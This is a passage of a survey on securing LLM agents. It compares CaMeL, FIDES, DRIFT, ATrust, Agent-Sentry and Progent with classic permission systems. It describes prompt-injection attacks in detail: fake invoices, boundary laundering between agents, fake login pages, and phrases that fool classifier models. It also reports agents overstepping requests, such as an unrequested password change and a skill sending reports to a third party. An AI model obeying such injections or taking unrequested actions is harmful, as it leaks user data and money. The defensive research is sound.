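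Costa and colleagues give a precise definition of the tasks for which a single sequence is enough. Let *D* be the set of situations the agent might find, such as the possible contents of a mailbox. For each situation *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each with a final answer, that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every situation:

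⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

"Send my three latest emails to Dana" is data-independent, because the agent can fetch the emails and forward them whatever they contain. "If one of them asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar" is data-dependent, as is the invoice task. A plan with branches can handle such tasks if the planner can list the possibilities beforehand. The planner can't do that for "do everything on my to-do list", because the list could contain anything.

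How much this limits an agent depends on the task. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging jobs, Costa and colleagues classified only 5 percent of the office tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43 percent of the banking and messaging tasks.

A planner can make failure less likely by adding branches. A branch for attachments would let the agent finish the invoice task, but outside data could then determine whether the agent takes that branch. A plan with a branch for every contingency would permit nearly any sequence of calls, which is also the problem with an imprecise call-sequence model. The alternative is to let the agent revise its plan during the run.

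### Labels on the data

The false account number gets through because a plan fixes the calls but not the values in them. Information-flow control deals with the values by labeling data and checking the labels before each call. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that does this for agents.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document, and Bob, Cy and Di may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of the two:

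{Ann, Bob, Cy} ∩ {Bob, Cy, Di} = {Bob, Cy}

A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its prompt, since any part of it may have influenced the output. Before a tool call, the software checks that any consequential action comes from trusted data and that information goes only to people allowed to read it.

The first rule would stop most of an ordinary agent's work, because everything the agent proposed after reading one untrusted email would be untrusted too. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner can tell a tool to send a variable's contents without seeing them itself, so its decisions remain trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and FIDES as two versions of the same arrangement, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. But FIDES's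 planner chooses one call at a time instead of writing the whole program first, and it can use any result that is safe for it to see.

Each argument keeps its own label, so a rule can be stricter about some arguments than others. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text. For payments, a rule could require a trusted account number. The number in Acme's email is untrusted, so the software would refuse the payment.

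The rule would block the payment to Acme even if the account number were correct, because genuine invoices also come from outside and a label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. To pay Acme, the agent would need the account number from a trusted source, such as a supplier record that the user had already checked. Costa and colleagues found that many banking tasks in their benchmark failed for this reason, since the agent had to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it.

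Girrens and Wang ran into the same conflict with SPA, which writes a complete plan and checks the labels throughout it before any tool runs. They attribute most of SPA's lost tasks to plans that passed untrusted results into sensitive actions. SPA also keeps the labels when it stores results for later. If the agent saves an invoice on Monday and the user says "pay yesterday's invoice" on Tuesday, the new planner sees a description of the saved item but not its contents, and the account number is still labeled untrusted.

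FIDES lets the planner receive a little outside information by querying an isolated model and restricting the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. Costa and colleagues rank answer types by how much information they can carry, from yes or no at the bottom, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text at the top. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence an action, because one bit is unlikely to carry a hidden instruction.

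Even a one-bit answer can have large effects in some tasks. In the invoice plan, the yes-or-no answer to "Is the bill under $500?" determines whether Dana sees the bill before the money goes out. Restricting the answer to yes or no prevents the email from introducing a new action, but the email can still trigger the wrong one of the two planned actions.

Labels can also miss influence that passes through a condition. Suppose a plan sets "needs approval" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the bill described in an email is $500 or more. If the email falsely gives an amount below $500, the value stays at "no". The email has in effect determined the value, but the program never copied anything from the email into it. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can leave such a value labelled as trusted, a flaw that Garby and colleagues identified. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues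 prove for FIDES also covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about what it read.

### When one agent gives instructions to another

A plan protects the agent only if everything the planner reads is trustworthy. This is harder to ensure when agents delegate work, because one agent's output becomes the request given to another.

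Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the data from a database agent, had the summary written, and included the summary in its request to a notification agent. The summary contained an instruction that had been planted in the database. The notification agent's planner treated the instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

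Each agent followed its own plan, but the system as a whole did something the user had not requested. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They fixed it by making agents pass instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction whose text depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data.

### A faithful plan can still include an excessive step

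The main limit of these designs in preventing excessive actions is that they keep an agent to its plan without checking whether the plan does too much. If the planner reads deep-work's SKILL.md as trusted text and follows the public copy, it will write a program that creates the report, sends it to Alex on Telegram and shows it to the user.

None of the three designs would stop the send. CaMeL's interpreter would run the send because it is in the program. If the model that generates ControlValve's graph also reads the skill, the graph will probably include an arrow to the Telegram step. Tool Filter would probably keep the Telegram tool, since the skill's instructions call for it.

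The labels in FIDES don't resolve this either. The instruction and the recipient both come from the trusted skill, so the send satisfies the rule that actions must come from trusted data. Costa and colleagues write that if this rule is used without the one about permitted readers, the agent can disclose data to an unlisted reader only in a trusted context, and one can assume that the disclosure is intentional. In this case the skill's author, not the user, intended the disclosure.

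The rule about permitted readers would block the send if only the user may read the session records. But it would also block the send when the user explicitly asks the agent to share the report with Alex, unless something adds Alex to the list of readers for that request. A label on the records can't indicate whether the user asked to share the report, so the rule works like a global permission.

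One possible remedy is to hide the skill from the planner until the plan exists. Girrens and Wang describe a system, ACE, that does something similar for tools. Its planner uses only the request to work out which abilities the task needs, and a later stage matches these to the installed tools. Nothing in the request "show my graph for the last seven days" would lead such a planner to write a Telegram step. But when Girrens and Wang tried this method in SPA, it often couldn't match the abilities to real tools. A planner that can't read a skill also can't use its step-by-step guidance, which is the reason for installing it. And if a script both draws the graph and uploads it, the plan may contain a single call that looks harmless.

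In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) list four conditions that a secure agent must meet. They credit CaMeL with two of them, that actions trace back to the user's instructions and that data goes only where it is allowed to go. They don't credit it with protecting the model's judgment from slanted content, such as self-praise in a paper that an AI is reviewing. CaMeL also doesn't confine tools and skills to their documented behavior, because it assumes that they work as described.

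Even that last condition may not be enough for deep-work, because a skill can stay within its documented behavior and still do more than a request needs. The condition would rule out secretly collecting details of the user's computer, but it might not rule out sharing the heatmap through Telegram, which the public copy's description mentions.

The planner can also add unnecessary calls without a skill telling it to, and Costa and colleagues note that models do this even when all the data is trusted. In one of their messaging tasks, the user had named the channel, but the planner looked up the list of channels anyway. In a banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The change broke no policy, partly because the agent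 hadn't read the untrusted description, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

Fixing the plan should prevent some needless uses of powerful tools. On ToolPrivBench, most of GPT-5.2's needless uses came after an ordinary tool had failed. An agent with a fixed plan can't switch to an administrator's tool at that point unless the plan already includes it.

But a planner that must choose every tool call in advance has more reason to include fallbacks. If the agent can't add a forgotten call later, omitting one does more harm, so Zhang and colleagues' cost model favors including a call even when the tool is less likely to be needed. If an omission goes from 4 times as bad as an unneeded call to 19 times as bad, the threshold for including the call falls from a 20 percent chance of needing the tool to 5 percent. None of these studies measured whether planners behave this way.

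One of the programs that Peters-Gill and colleagues print contains fallbacks. The user asked which sensors on a particular chiller at a site called MAIN were relevant to overheating. The planner, Claude Fable 5, wrote a second query in case the first returned an error. In the program for another agent, it specified that the agent should use the first site on the list if MAIN was missing. These steps only read sensor names, so they could do little harm. A similar fallback in a program that deletes files or pays bills could act on something the user never mentioned.

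A written plan at least lets people and software inspect the steps before the agent acts. SPA already checks labels at this stage, and a reviewer could also apply the authorization test to each step. Necessity is harder to check from the plan alone. Software could flag any step whose result no later step uses. This would catch the send to Alex, but it would also flag the payment to Acme, which is the purpose of that task. To tell the two apart, the reviewer has to check what the user asked for.

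## Changing the allowed sequence while the task runs

An agent can plan some tasks completely in advance, such as paying a bill saved in a named file, where it has to read the file and send the money. Online shopping is less predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that need replanning, gives the example of a checkout page that displays "Please log in first." The agent learns about the login only when it reaches that page, and a fixed plan without a login step fails there.

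A planner could add a login branch to every purchase, but websites can require many other steps. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes a bank transfer that the agent can finish only by entering a one-time code, which the bank requests after receiving the order.

The login message is also an instruction in outside data, so it looks much like a prompt injection. In the same transfer task, an attacker's message on an electricity company's website said that the agent first had to be authorized on another site, which asked for the user's bank account number and password. The agent can't buy anything that requires a login if a defence ignores every instruction in outside data, but it may hand over the password if the defence accepts every plausible next step.

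The DRIFT, ATrust and Agent-Sentry systems allow the permitted sequence of calls to change during a task. They differ in how they would handle an example in which a user asks an agent to buy the kettle in their online shopping cart. The user's email address and password for the shop are in a file called my_info.txt. When the checkout page shows an instruction to log in, the agent needs two unplanned calls, one to read the file and one to log in. The systems' developers did not test this exact task, so the outcomes described here follow from the designs.

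### Judging departures from a plan

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a planner model that sees only the user's request. The planner writes the shortest sequence of functions that should complete the task. It also writes a checklist of the parameters each function needs and where their values should come from. For the kettle, the sequence might be "view cart, check out". The checklist catches changes that leave the sequence the same. For example, if a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, an injection could make the agent use the same function to book one from London to New York.

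DRIFT's validator compares each proposed call with the sequence and the checklist, and the call runs if it matches both. If the function is not in the sequence, a model classifies its privilege: "Read" for only reading data, "Write" for changing data, or "Execute" for interacting with a third party, such as by sending an email. DRIFT approves unplanned Read calls automatically. For unplanned Write and Execute calls, a model judges whether the agent is still working on the user's task.

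In the kettle task, reading my_info.txt is a Read call, so DRIFT allows it. Logging in would probably count as Execute, because it contacts the shop. The judging model receives the request, the planned sequence and the sequence so far, and it should approve the login because people often log in to buy things. If it does, DRIFT runs the login and adds it to the sequence and checklist for the rest of the task. If it does not, DRIFT asks the user for approval. The experiments had no user to ask, so Li and colleagues counted every approval request as refused.

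The judging model never receives the checkout page, so an injection there can't reach it directly. However, the sequences it compares contain only function names, which show that the agent is trying to log in but not to which site.

This may help explain a failure in Zhang and Lu's transfer task. The user had asked the agent to send Alice the balance of an account, minus enough to cover the electricity bill. The agent had to fill in a web form to look up the bill. The injection led it to use the same function to submit the user's bank details to the attacker's site, and DRIFT did not stop it. Zhang and Lu chose this case to illustrate their own system's advantages, so it shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

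Another DRIFT component, the isolator, should have removed the injection. It reads every tool result and masks instructions that conflict with the user's request before the agent sees them. "Please log in first" does not conflict with buying a kettle, so the isolator should leave it in place. A fake authorization step is harder to classify because it is presented as part of the task.

Li and colleagues measured what each component contributes by adding them one at a time. They used GPT-4o-mini on the AgentDojo benchmark:

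| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55% | 30.67% |
| Fixed sequence and checklist | 43.22% | 2.14% |
| Validator added | 58.48% | 5.41% |
| Isolator added as well | 57.29% | 1.35% |

The validator recovered about three-quarters of the task completion lost under the fixed plan, but attacks succeeded two and a half times as often. The isolator more than reversed that increase. Attackers can target the isolator because it reads untrusted text, but when Li and colleagues added text telling it that there were no conflicting instructions, the attack success rate rose only to 2.05 percent.

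The validator helped most with longer tasks. Agents with a fixed plan did much worse once a task needed three or more calls, while agents with the validator stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues also identified six tasks whose real instructions were in an outside source, such as an email with a to-do list. DRIFT completed 17.8 percent of these, compared with 25.7 percent for an agent with no defence.

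DRIFT approves all Read calls automatically, so an agent that needs only a bank balance could fetch the transaction history too. This is a weakness if the aim is to prevent excessive actions. A function that opens web pages might also be labeled Read, even though it can send private data to the site's operator in the web address.

### Admitting text instead of approving calls

ATrust keeps a set of trusted information to control which parts of each tool result the agent can use. The set starts with only the user's request and grows during the task. ATrust does not write a plan or refuse individual calls.

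After each call, a small model reads the raw result together with the trusted set and the call that produced the result. It divides the result into segments and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust removes greetings and other padding from the related segments and adds what remains to the trusted set. If *q* is the request and *E*ₜ is the trusted set after result *t*, then:

*E*₀ = *q*

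*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ + the related segments of result *t*

The agent uses the new set to choose its next call. Any tool result can therefore change what the agent does if the small model classifies part of it as relevant.

On the checkout page, this model should keep the login message and drop any advertisements and any injected order to buy something else. When the agent opens my_info.txt, the model should keep the email address and password for the shop, because the login message already in the trusted set makes them relevant. Compared with the request alone, a password might seem unrelated to a kettle. The agent then logs in, and ATrust does not check the login call itself.

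Zhang and Lu tested whether the growing set helps by making the model compare each result with only the original request. On AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 3.61 to 14.04 percent, and task completion under attack fell from 46.20 to 42.58 percent. The agent was therefore both safer and more useful when the set could grow. Part of the difference may come from training, though, because the model had been trained to use the accumulated set and was then tested without it.

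ATrust leaves out a segment where another system would refuse, and an agent that loses necessary information may guess. In the transfer task, a different defence, PIGuard, detected the injection and removed the whole electricity page. The agent assumed that the $156.90 bill was $100 and sent Alice $1,710 of the $1,810 in the account. ATrust removed the injection but kept the bill, so the agent sent the right amount. However, ATrust could cause the same mistake if its model marked the bill as unrelated.

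Because this model reads untrusted text, an attacker can try to influence it. When Zhang and Lu added the sentence "The following information sources are all trusted and useful" to each injection, the attack success rate rose from 3.61 to 12.11 percent. An automated method of rewriting injections raised it less, to 8.26 percent.

Training seems to matter more than size for this job. Zhang and Lu trained the 4-billion-parameter model on only 1,030 examples. When they replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, without special training, the attack success rate was 23.74 percent. With Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, it was 35.06 percent.

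### Learning from earlier runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) compares each new action with records of an agent's past runs, including both legitimate runs and successful attacks. It checks only calls that have an outside or lasting effect, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Agent-Sentry requires the agent to report where each argument in a call came from, which may be the user's request or an earlier tool result, and whether it copied, derived or made up the value. It turns these reports into a provenance graph, which shows how values passed from one call to the next. The tools that fetch data have also been divided into trusted ones, such as those that read the user's contact list, and untrusted ones, such as those that read incoming email.

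The agent may misreport where a value came from, especially if an injection has misled it. Agent-Sentry therefore checks whether the value appears in the source the agent names, and whether it also appears in untrusted text the agent read earlier. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these checks only reduce the dependence on the agent's account.

The first layer classifies each action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. Sequeira and colleagues built two versions of it. One uses XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. It uses 17 features of the graph, such as the fraction of arguments that came from untrusted sources, to calculate the probability that an action is malicious. It allows the action if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and classifies it as ambiguous in between.

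The other version uses rules built from 11 hand-written tests. One test checks whether the action has ever followed the previous one in a legitimate run. If a combination of test results occurred only in legitimate runs, the rules allow the action, and if it occurred only in attacks, they block it. Combinations that occurred in both are ambiguous. This version allows any action that matches no rule, so it does not strictly confine the agent to what it has done before.

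Ambiguous actions go to the second layer, which has an allowlist of sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, from earlier legitimate runs. It allows an action if the values are on the list and come from trusted sources. It sends all other actions to the third layer and never blocks any itself. The list leaves out amounts, one-time codes, web addresses and message texts because these change too often.

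The third layer is a language model that judges whether the action fits the user's request. It receives the request, the proposed call, the reported sources and short excerpts of the untrusted text. It decides whether each value came from ordinary content, such as the account number on a bill, or from an instruction aimed at the agent. Sequeira and colleagues note that the model won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one.

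Either the first layer or the judge would decide whether to allow the login for the kettle. The email address and password are sensitive values that come from a file, which Agent-Sentry treats as an untrusted source. If earlier legitimate runs included similar logins, the first layer would probably allow this one. Otherwise, the XGBoost version might classify the call as similar to an attack and block it at once.

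If the first layer is unsure, the second passes the login to the judge because the file is untrusted. The password came from a plain record of the user's details, which would give the judge a reason to allow the call. But under its prompt, it must also block actions driven by instructions that the user never asked about, and "Please log in first" could fit that description. A block is final, with no request for the user's approval. The experiments replayed recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent could recover from a block, for instance by checking out as a guest.

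### Agent-Sentry's results

Sequeira and colleagues' abstract reports that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3 percent of successful injections and allowed 95.1 percent of benign runs. "Successful" here means that the attack had worked on the agent when it was recorded. The figures are for the rule-based version on 670 runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and the rules and allowlist came from the same 670 runs. Sequeira and colleagues chose this setup to match rival systems whose policies draw on the whole benchmark. It does not show how well Agent-Sentry handles new tasks, which other tests measured:

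| Version and source of its rules or training | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, from the same runs as the test | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Rules, from other runs in the benchmarks | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| XGBoost, mainly from other runs in the benchmarks | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Rules, from a separate dataset | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| XGBoost, from a separate dataset | 64.4% | 90.9% |

The rule-based version blocked 12.9 percent of benign runs it had not seen, compared with 4.9 percent in the headline result. Its ability to stop attacks hardly changed.

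The headline figure for benign runs is 95.1 percent in the paper's abstract and its comparison with other systems, but 95.4 percent in the introduction and a table of results for each agent. The seven agents in that table average 96.2 percent. Their average for blocked attacks is 95.2 percent, not the reported 94.3 percent. Sequeira and colleagues do not explain these differences, which are small compared with the drop on unseen runs.

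They tested the separate layers on the larger dataset, which they created. It contains 5,380 runs, many based on reworded versions of the same request. They put all versions of a request in either the training set or the test set, so the system could not score well by recognizing a paraphrase of a request from training.

| Layers used | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Share of calls that reach the judge |
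|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% | 3.1% |
| All three, with rules | 89.3% | 95.3% | 31.0% |
| First two, with XGBoost | 93.7% | 96.3% | None |
| First two, with rules | 85.1% | 96.2% | None |
| Judge alone | 98.0% | 95.4% | All |

The results without a judge exclude runs in which an action stayed ambiguous. Sequeira and colleagues report that these make up 3.1 percent of runs with XGBoost and 31.0 percent with rules. Those are exactly the shares of individual calls that reach the judge in the full system. An average run has two calls, so one would expect the share of runs to be somewhat higher.

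The 3.1 percent figure is for XGBoost on the larger dataset, while the headline figure of 95.1 percent is for the rules on the 670 benchmark runs. On the larger dataset, the rules sent nearly a third of calls to the judge.

The judge alone allowed more benign runs than the full system did, and it blocked almost as many attacks. The earlier layers mainly reduce the average delay, from 2.4 seconds per run to about 0.07 seconds with XGBoost. They also leave fewer decisions to the judge, which an attacker may be able to influence. The judge's good results depended on a carefully tuned prompt. With a simpler prompt, the same model allowed only 82.0 percent of benign runs and blocked 75.5 percent of attacks.

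### What else can use the same route

Any mechanism that lets the agent log in to buy a kettle can be exploited by an attacker who imitates what the mechanism accepts. DRIFT may allow a harmful call if its function seems to fit the task. An attacker needs text that looks relevant to get past ATrust, and an action that resembles earlier legitimate ones to get past Agent-Sentry. Removing these routes would stop the attacks that use them, but it would also prevent the agent from buying the kettle.

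A new step is hard to judge because the evidence about it is often in untrusted text. To tell the shop's login page from a fake one, a model needs the site's address, which may come from the page itself. If the model reads the page, a false explanation of why the address differs from the shop's may mislead it. Ordinary code could check that the login and checkout pages belong to the same site, but someone would have to write such a check for each kind of unforeseen step.

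In the hardest cases, DRIFT requests approval from the user, who knows what they wanted. This works only if users read the requests carefully, but Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted nearly all the requests they received.

A system that learns from past runs may also mistake a rare but legitimate task for an attack. Sequeira and colleagues say that forwarding an email and then deleting it is unusual and may indicate an attack, because an attacker might want to hide the evidence. But someone leaving a job might ask an agent to forward personal emails to a home address and delete them from the work account. The fewer legitimate runs the system was trained on, the more often it will make this mistake. The benchmark's shopping agent had only 11 benign runs, and the XGBoost version allowed just 4 of them when tested on runs excluded from its training data.

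The second problem is that past runs may contain excessive actions. Sequeira and colleagues label a run as benign if the agent completed the task and the data it could read contained no injection. Suppose they had recorded an agent that used the deep-work skill, which sends every report to Alex on Telegram. Those runs would count as benign, and Alex's Telegram ID would go on the allowlist. The first layer could learn that a send normally follows a report, and allow the send even for a user who only wants to see the graph. The call would then never reach the judge, which compares actions with the request.

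Updating the system with new runs, as Sequeira and colleagues suggest, would give it more examples of rare tasks, but also more examples of the unwanted send. One remedy is to apply Wu and colleagues' tests of authorization and necessity to the recorded actions before the update, and label the excessive ones as actions to block. This would take at least one replay for each action that passed the authorization test.

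DRIFT has a better chance of stopping deep-work's send. Its planner works from the request alone, so the send would be an unplanned Execute call, which the model would have to judge. But the model is instructed to object only if the agent has "significantly diverged" from the task. An agent that displays the graph and also sends it to Alex is still doing what the user asked, so the model could reasonably approve the send. To apply the authorization test, the model would need instructions to check whether the request covers this particular call.

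## How conventional permission systems compare

Operating systems and databases have long used permission systems, which decide whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given object. Several already apply to an agent running the deep-work skill, such as the file permissions on the user's computer and the login to the user's Telegram account. None of them stops the unwanted message to Alex, because the agent has permission to read the session records and a valid Telegram login.

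### Subjects, operations and objects

The classic model of a permission system is the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. When the agent tries to message Alex, the system checks the cell in the agent's row and the column for Alex's chat, and allows the message if that cell contains "send".

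The decision depends on three things:

allowed(subject, operation, object)

All three are the same whether or not the user asked for deep-work's report to go to Alex, so the system must give the same answer in both cases.

Role-based access control makes a large matrix easier to manage. An administrator assigns permissions to roles, such as "accountant", and then assigns roles to people or programs. As with the roles in Uppala's proxy, these permissions don't change with the user's request.

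An administrator can get around the problem by treating each task as a new subject. "Agent showing the graph" would have a row with no entry for Telegram, and "agent sharing the graph" would have a row that allows a message to Alex. The same check then gives the right answer in both cases. But someone has to read each request and fill in a row before the agent starts, which takes the same judgment as deciding whether a guard's condition holds.

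Changing permissions this often makes it harder to know what an agent might eventually be able to do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) reports that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed it is generally hard to decide whether a subject can acquire a right through a series of permitted changes, unless the system restricts those changes. An administrator can therefore check every entry in the current matrix and still not know what rights an agent could later obtain.

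Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one agent can read payroll records and write to a shared folder, while another can read that folder and email outsiders. Together they can leak the payroll, though neither could do so alone. Parisel proposes finding such combinations by mapping which agents can influence each other through shared resources or direct messages. The map shows only what could happen, and Parisel illustrates the method with an example company but doesn't test it on a real one.

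### Whose authority the agent uses

When deep-work sends its report, the skill's author chooses the recipient and the agent uses the user's account. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described a similar mixture of authorities in a compiler belonging to Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. It also wrote debugging output to whatever file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler opened that file with its own authority and overwrote the billing information.

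Blocking that file name would not have solved the problem, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users might have had a legitimate reason to write there. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs soon needed to choose among more than two authorities.

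Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who couldn't write to the billing file couldn't give the compiler a capability to write to it.

In a capability version of deep-work, a request to see the graph would give the agent access to the session records and the screen. SKILL.md could still contain Alex's Telegram ID, but the ID would only identify Alex, not authorize the agent to send anything. If a user selected the report and picked Alex from a contact list, that choice could create a capability to send the report to Alex once.

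A typed request is harder to handle because a model would have to turn "let Alex see this week's progress" into a capability, and it might choose the wrong file or the wrong Alex. Capabilities keep the skill's author from borrowing the user's authority, but the model still has to interpret what the user wants.

### Permissions on phones

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation, and users could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) examined whether apps requested more permissions than they needed. Android's documentation gave the permission requirements for only 78 of the functions that apps could call, so the researchers tested the system itself and found requirements for 1,259.

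They then built a tool called Stowaway, which compares the permissions an app requests with those its code uses. About a third of the 940 apps they tested requested at least one permission they did not need. More than half of these had only one extra permission, and 6 percent had more than four. The researchers found signs that developers were trying to request the minimum but sometimes failed because of poor documentation.

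Stowaway measures what an app needs across all its features. If a phone version of deep-work uploaded every report, it would use its network permission each time, so Stowaway would count the permission as necessary. SkillScope measures what a particular request needs, so its finding that 9.6 percent of marketplace skills took an excessive action isn't comparable with Stowaway's result.

Later versions of Android prompt the user for sensitive permissions while an app is running. For location, camera and microphone, the user can grant access just once, which comes close to a permission for a single task. The drawback is that the user has to answer another prompt each time.

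### Permission for one step of a job

Companies also have jobs whose steps need different permissions. For example, one employee may request a refund, another approve it and a third pay it. In 1999, Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri formalized rules for software that manages such workflows. Parisel explains that these rules can restrict who performs each task and how the tasks are carried out across the whole workflow, so an employee's permission to pay can depend on who approved the refund.

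Making permission depend on the task is an older idea than AI agents. Deep-work could have one workflow for viewing a report and another for sharing it. The agent would read the records and draw the graph in both, but it could send the report only during the last step of the sharing workflow. Both users would get what they asked for.

SkillScope's groups of requests resemble these workflows, since one group contains local-report tasks and the other external-sharing tasks. The main difference is how a job begins. An employee can start a workflow by choosing a form, and that choice determines which rules apply, but an agent receives a sentence, and a model has to work out which kind of job it describes.

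### Five points of comparison

The table compares a permission system that keeps its grants from one task to the next with SkillScope's guards and with a plan fixed in advance, as in CaMeL.

| | Standing permissions | Guard in a skill | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision depends on | Subject, operation and object | The request, as the agent's model interprets it | A plan that a model wrote from the request |
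| Which actions it covers | Every action that passes through the check | Only the actions SkillScope identified | Every tool call, but not what happens inside a tool |
| What happens by default | The system refuses anything without a grant | The agent skips a guarded action and may take any other | The agent can't make a call outside the plan |
| Who writes the rule | An administrator, developer or user | SkillScope, using its test requests | A planner model, for each request |
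| What an auditor can inspect | The grants, and a log of decisions if the system keeps one | The written condition, but not how the model applied it | The plan and a log of calls |

A permission system covers every action only if its checks can't be bypassed. Felt and colleagues found that Android had no central policy for checking permissions. Different parts of the system called the permission check separately, so protection depended on programmers putting each call in the right place. Apps could also bypass any check in the library they used to reach the system by contacting the system process directly. Agent developers face the same problem when a model can make a change through a shell command instead of the tool they restricted.

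Refusing by default is less useful when permissions persist. Once a user lets an agent use Telegram for one report, the default no longer applies to later Telegram messages. A guard checks the request each time, but it doesn't make actions that SkillScope missed any harder to reach.

A permission system's log can record that the agent sent a file to Alex at 10:14 and had permission to do so. To tell whether sending the file was excessive, an auditor also needs the request the agent was working on. A useful log for an agent should therefore record each action with the request that led to it.

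A permission system's main advantage is that it blocks forbidden actions even when the model ignores its instructions. SkillScope's guards depend on the model, and they still let about 11 percent of excessive instances through. For dangers that SkillScope leaves to other defences, such as an attack through an unknown flaw in a software package that a skill uses, Wu and colleagues recommend isolation, package checks, rules enforced at run time and filtering of outgoing traffic.

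### Writing permissions for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new set of permissions for each request, much like adding a row to the access matrix. Each rule in a Progent policy allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and refuses any call that no rule allows.

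Their main example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". A model writes the first policy from the request and the list of tools. At this point, the only permitted call is a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to change:

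| What the agent has learned | Change to the policy | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs recent emails and Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up the Slack account and sending Slack messages | Expansion, which needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow Slack messages only to alice | Narrowing, which is automatic |
| The recent emails include one with an injection | None | None |

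By the time the agent has read the emails, the policy contains four rules, shown here in simplified form:

```
allow search_emails   if sender = "alice@gmail.com"
                      and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     if recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg  if to = "alice"
```

One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the agent tries to obey, the software blocks the call because no rule allows `send_email`. It returns the reason to the agent and repeats the user's request, and the agent can then post the summary to Slack.

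A model also proposes the updates. It first decides whether a tool call might require an update, without seeing the result of the call. If so, it reads the result and writes a new policy. An injection could persuade it to add `send_email`, so Progent compares the old and new policies using a solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement holds for all possible values. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if:

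*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent automatically applies policy changes that only narrow the agent's permissions and treats any other change as an expansion that needs approval. Replacing Alice with Bob as the only allowed Slack recipient would be an expansion because the old policy did not allow messages to Bob. The solver checks only whether the next policy adds a right, so it avoids the difficulty that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied, of predicting every right the agent might acquire.

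The solver can detect an expansion but can't determine whether the task requires it. In the example, the legitimate need for Slack and the malicious request to forward the inbox both come from emails. If the approver refuses every expansion, the attack fails, but the agent can't post the summary. Accepting every expansion would let the agent finish but could also give the attacker access to `send_email`.

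In most of their experiments, Shi and colleagues accepted all expansions automatically, to represent a careless user. The results therefore depend largely on how well the model wrote its policies, because the solver could not block anything in those runs. Villa and colleagues warn that hostile tool results may cause a Progent update to relax the rules. The solver guards against this only if someone reviews the expansions.

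In Progent, an organization can add permanent rules that override those written for a task. A task policy then can't allow a call that the organization always forbids, or forbid one that it always allows. In one benchmark, Shi and colleagues always allowed read-only tools that they considered non-sensitive, so Progent would not stop an agent from using those tools more than a task required.

Progent could handle both deep-work users correctly. For "show my graph", the first policy should not include Telegram. If the agent read SKILL.md and the model then proposed adding Telegram, the solver would flag this as an expansion of the policy, and the approver could refuse it. For "send my graph to Alex on Telegram", the first policy should already include the send. These outcomes are predictions from Progent's design, since Shi and colleagues tested it against prompt injection but not against excessive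 skills.

Like a fixed plan, Progent can't separate the two actions in a script that both draws and uploads the graph. The version that end users can install without changing their agent's code also can't check the agent's built-in tools, because calls to them don't pass through Progent's proxy.

### Rules that the agent cannot change

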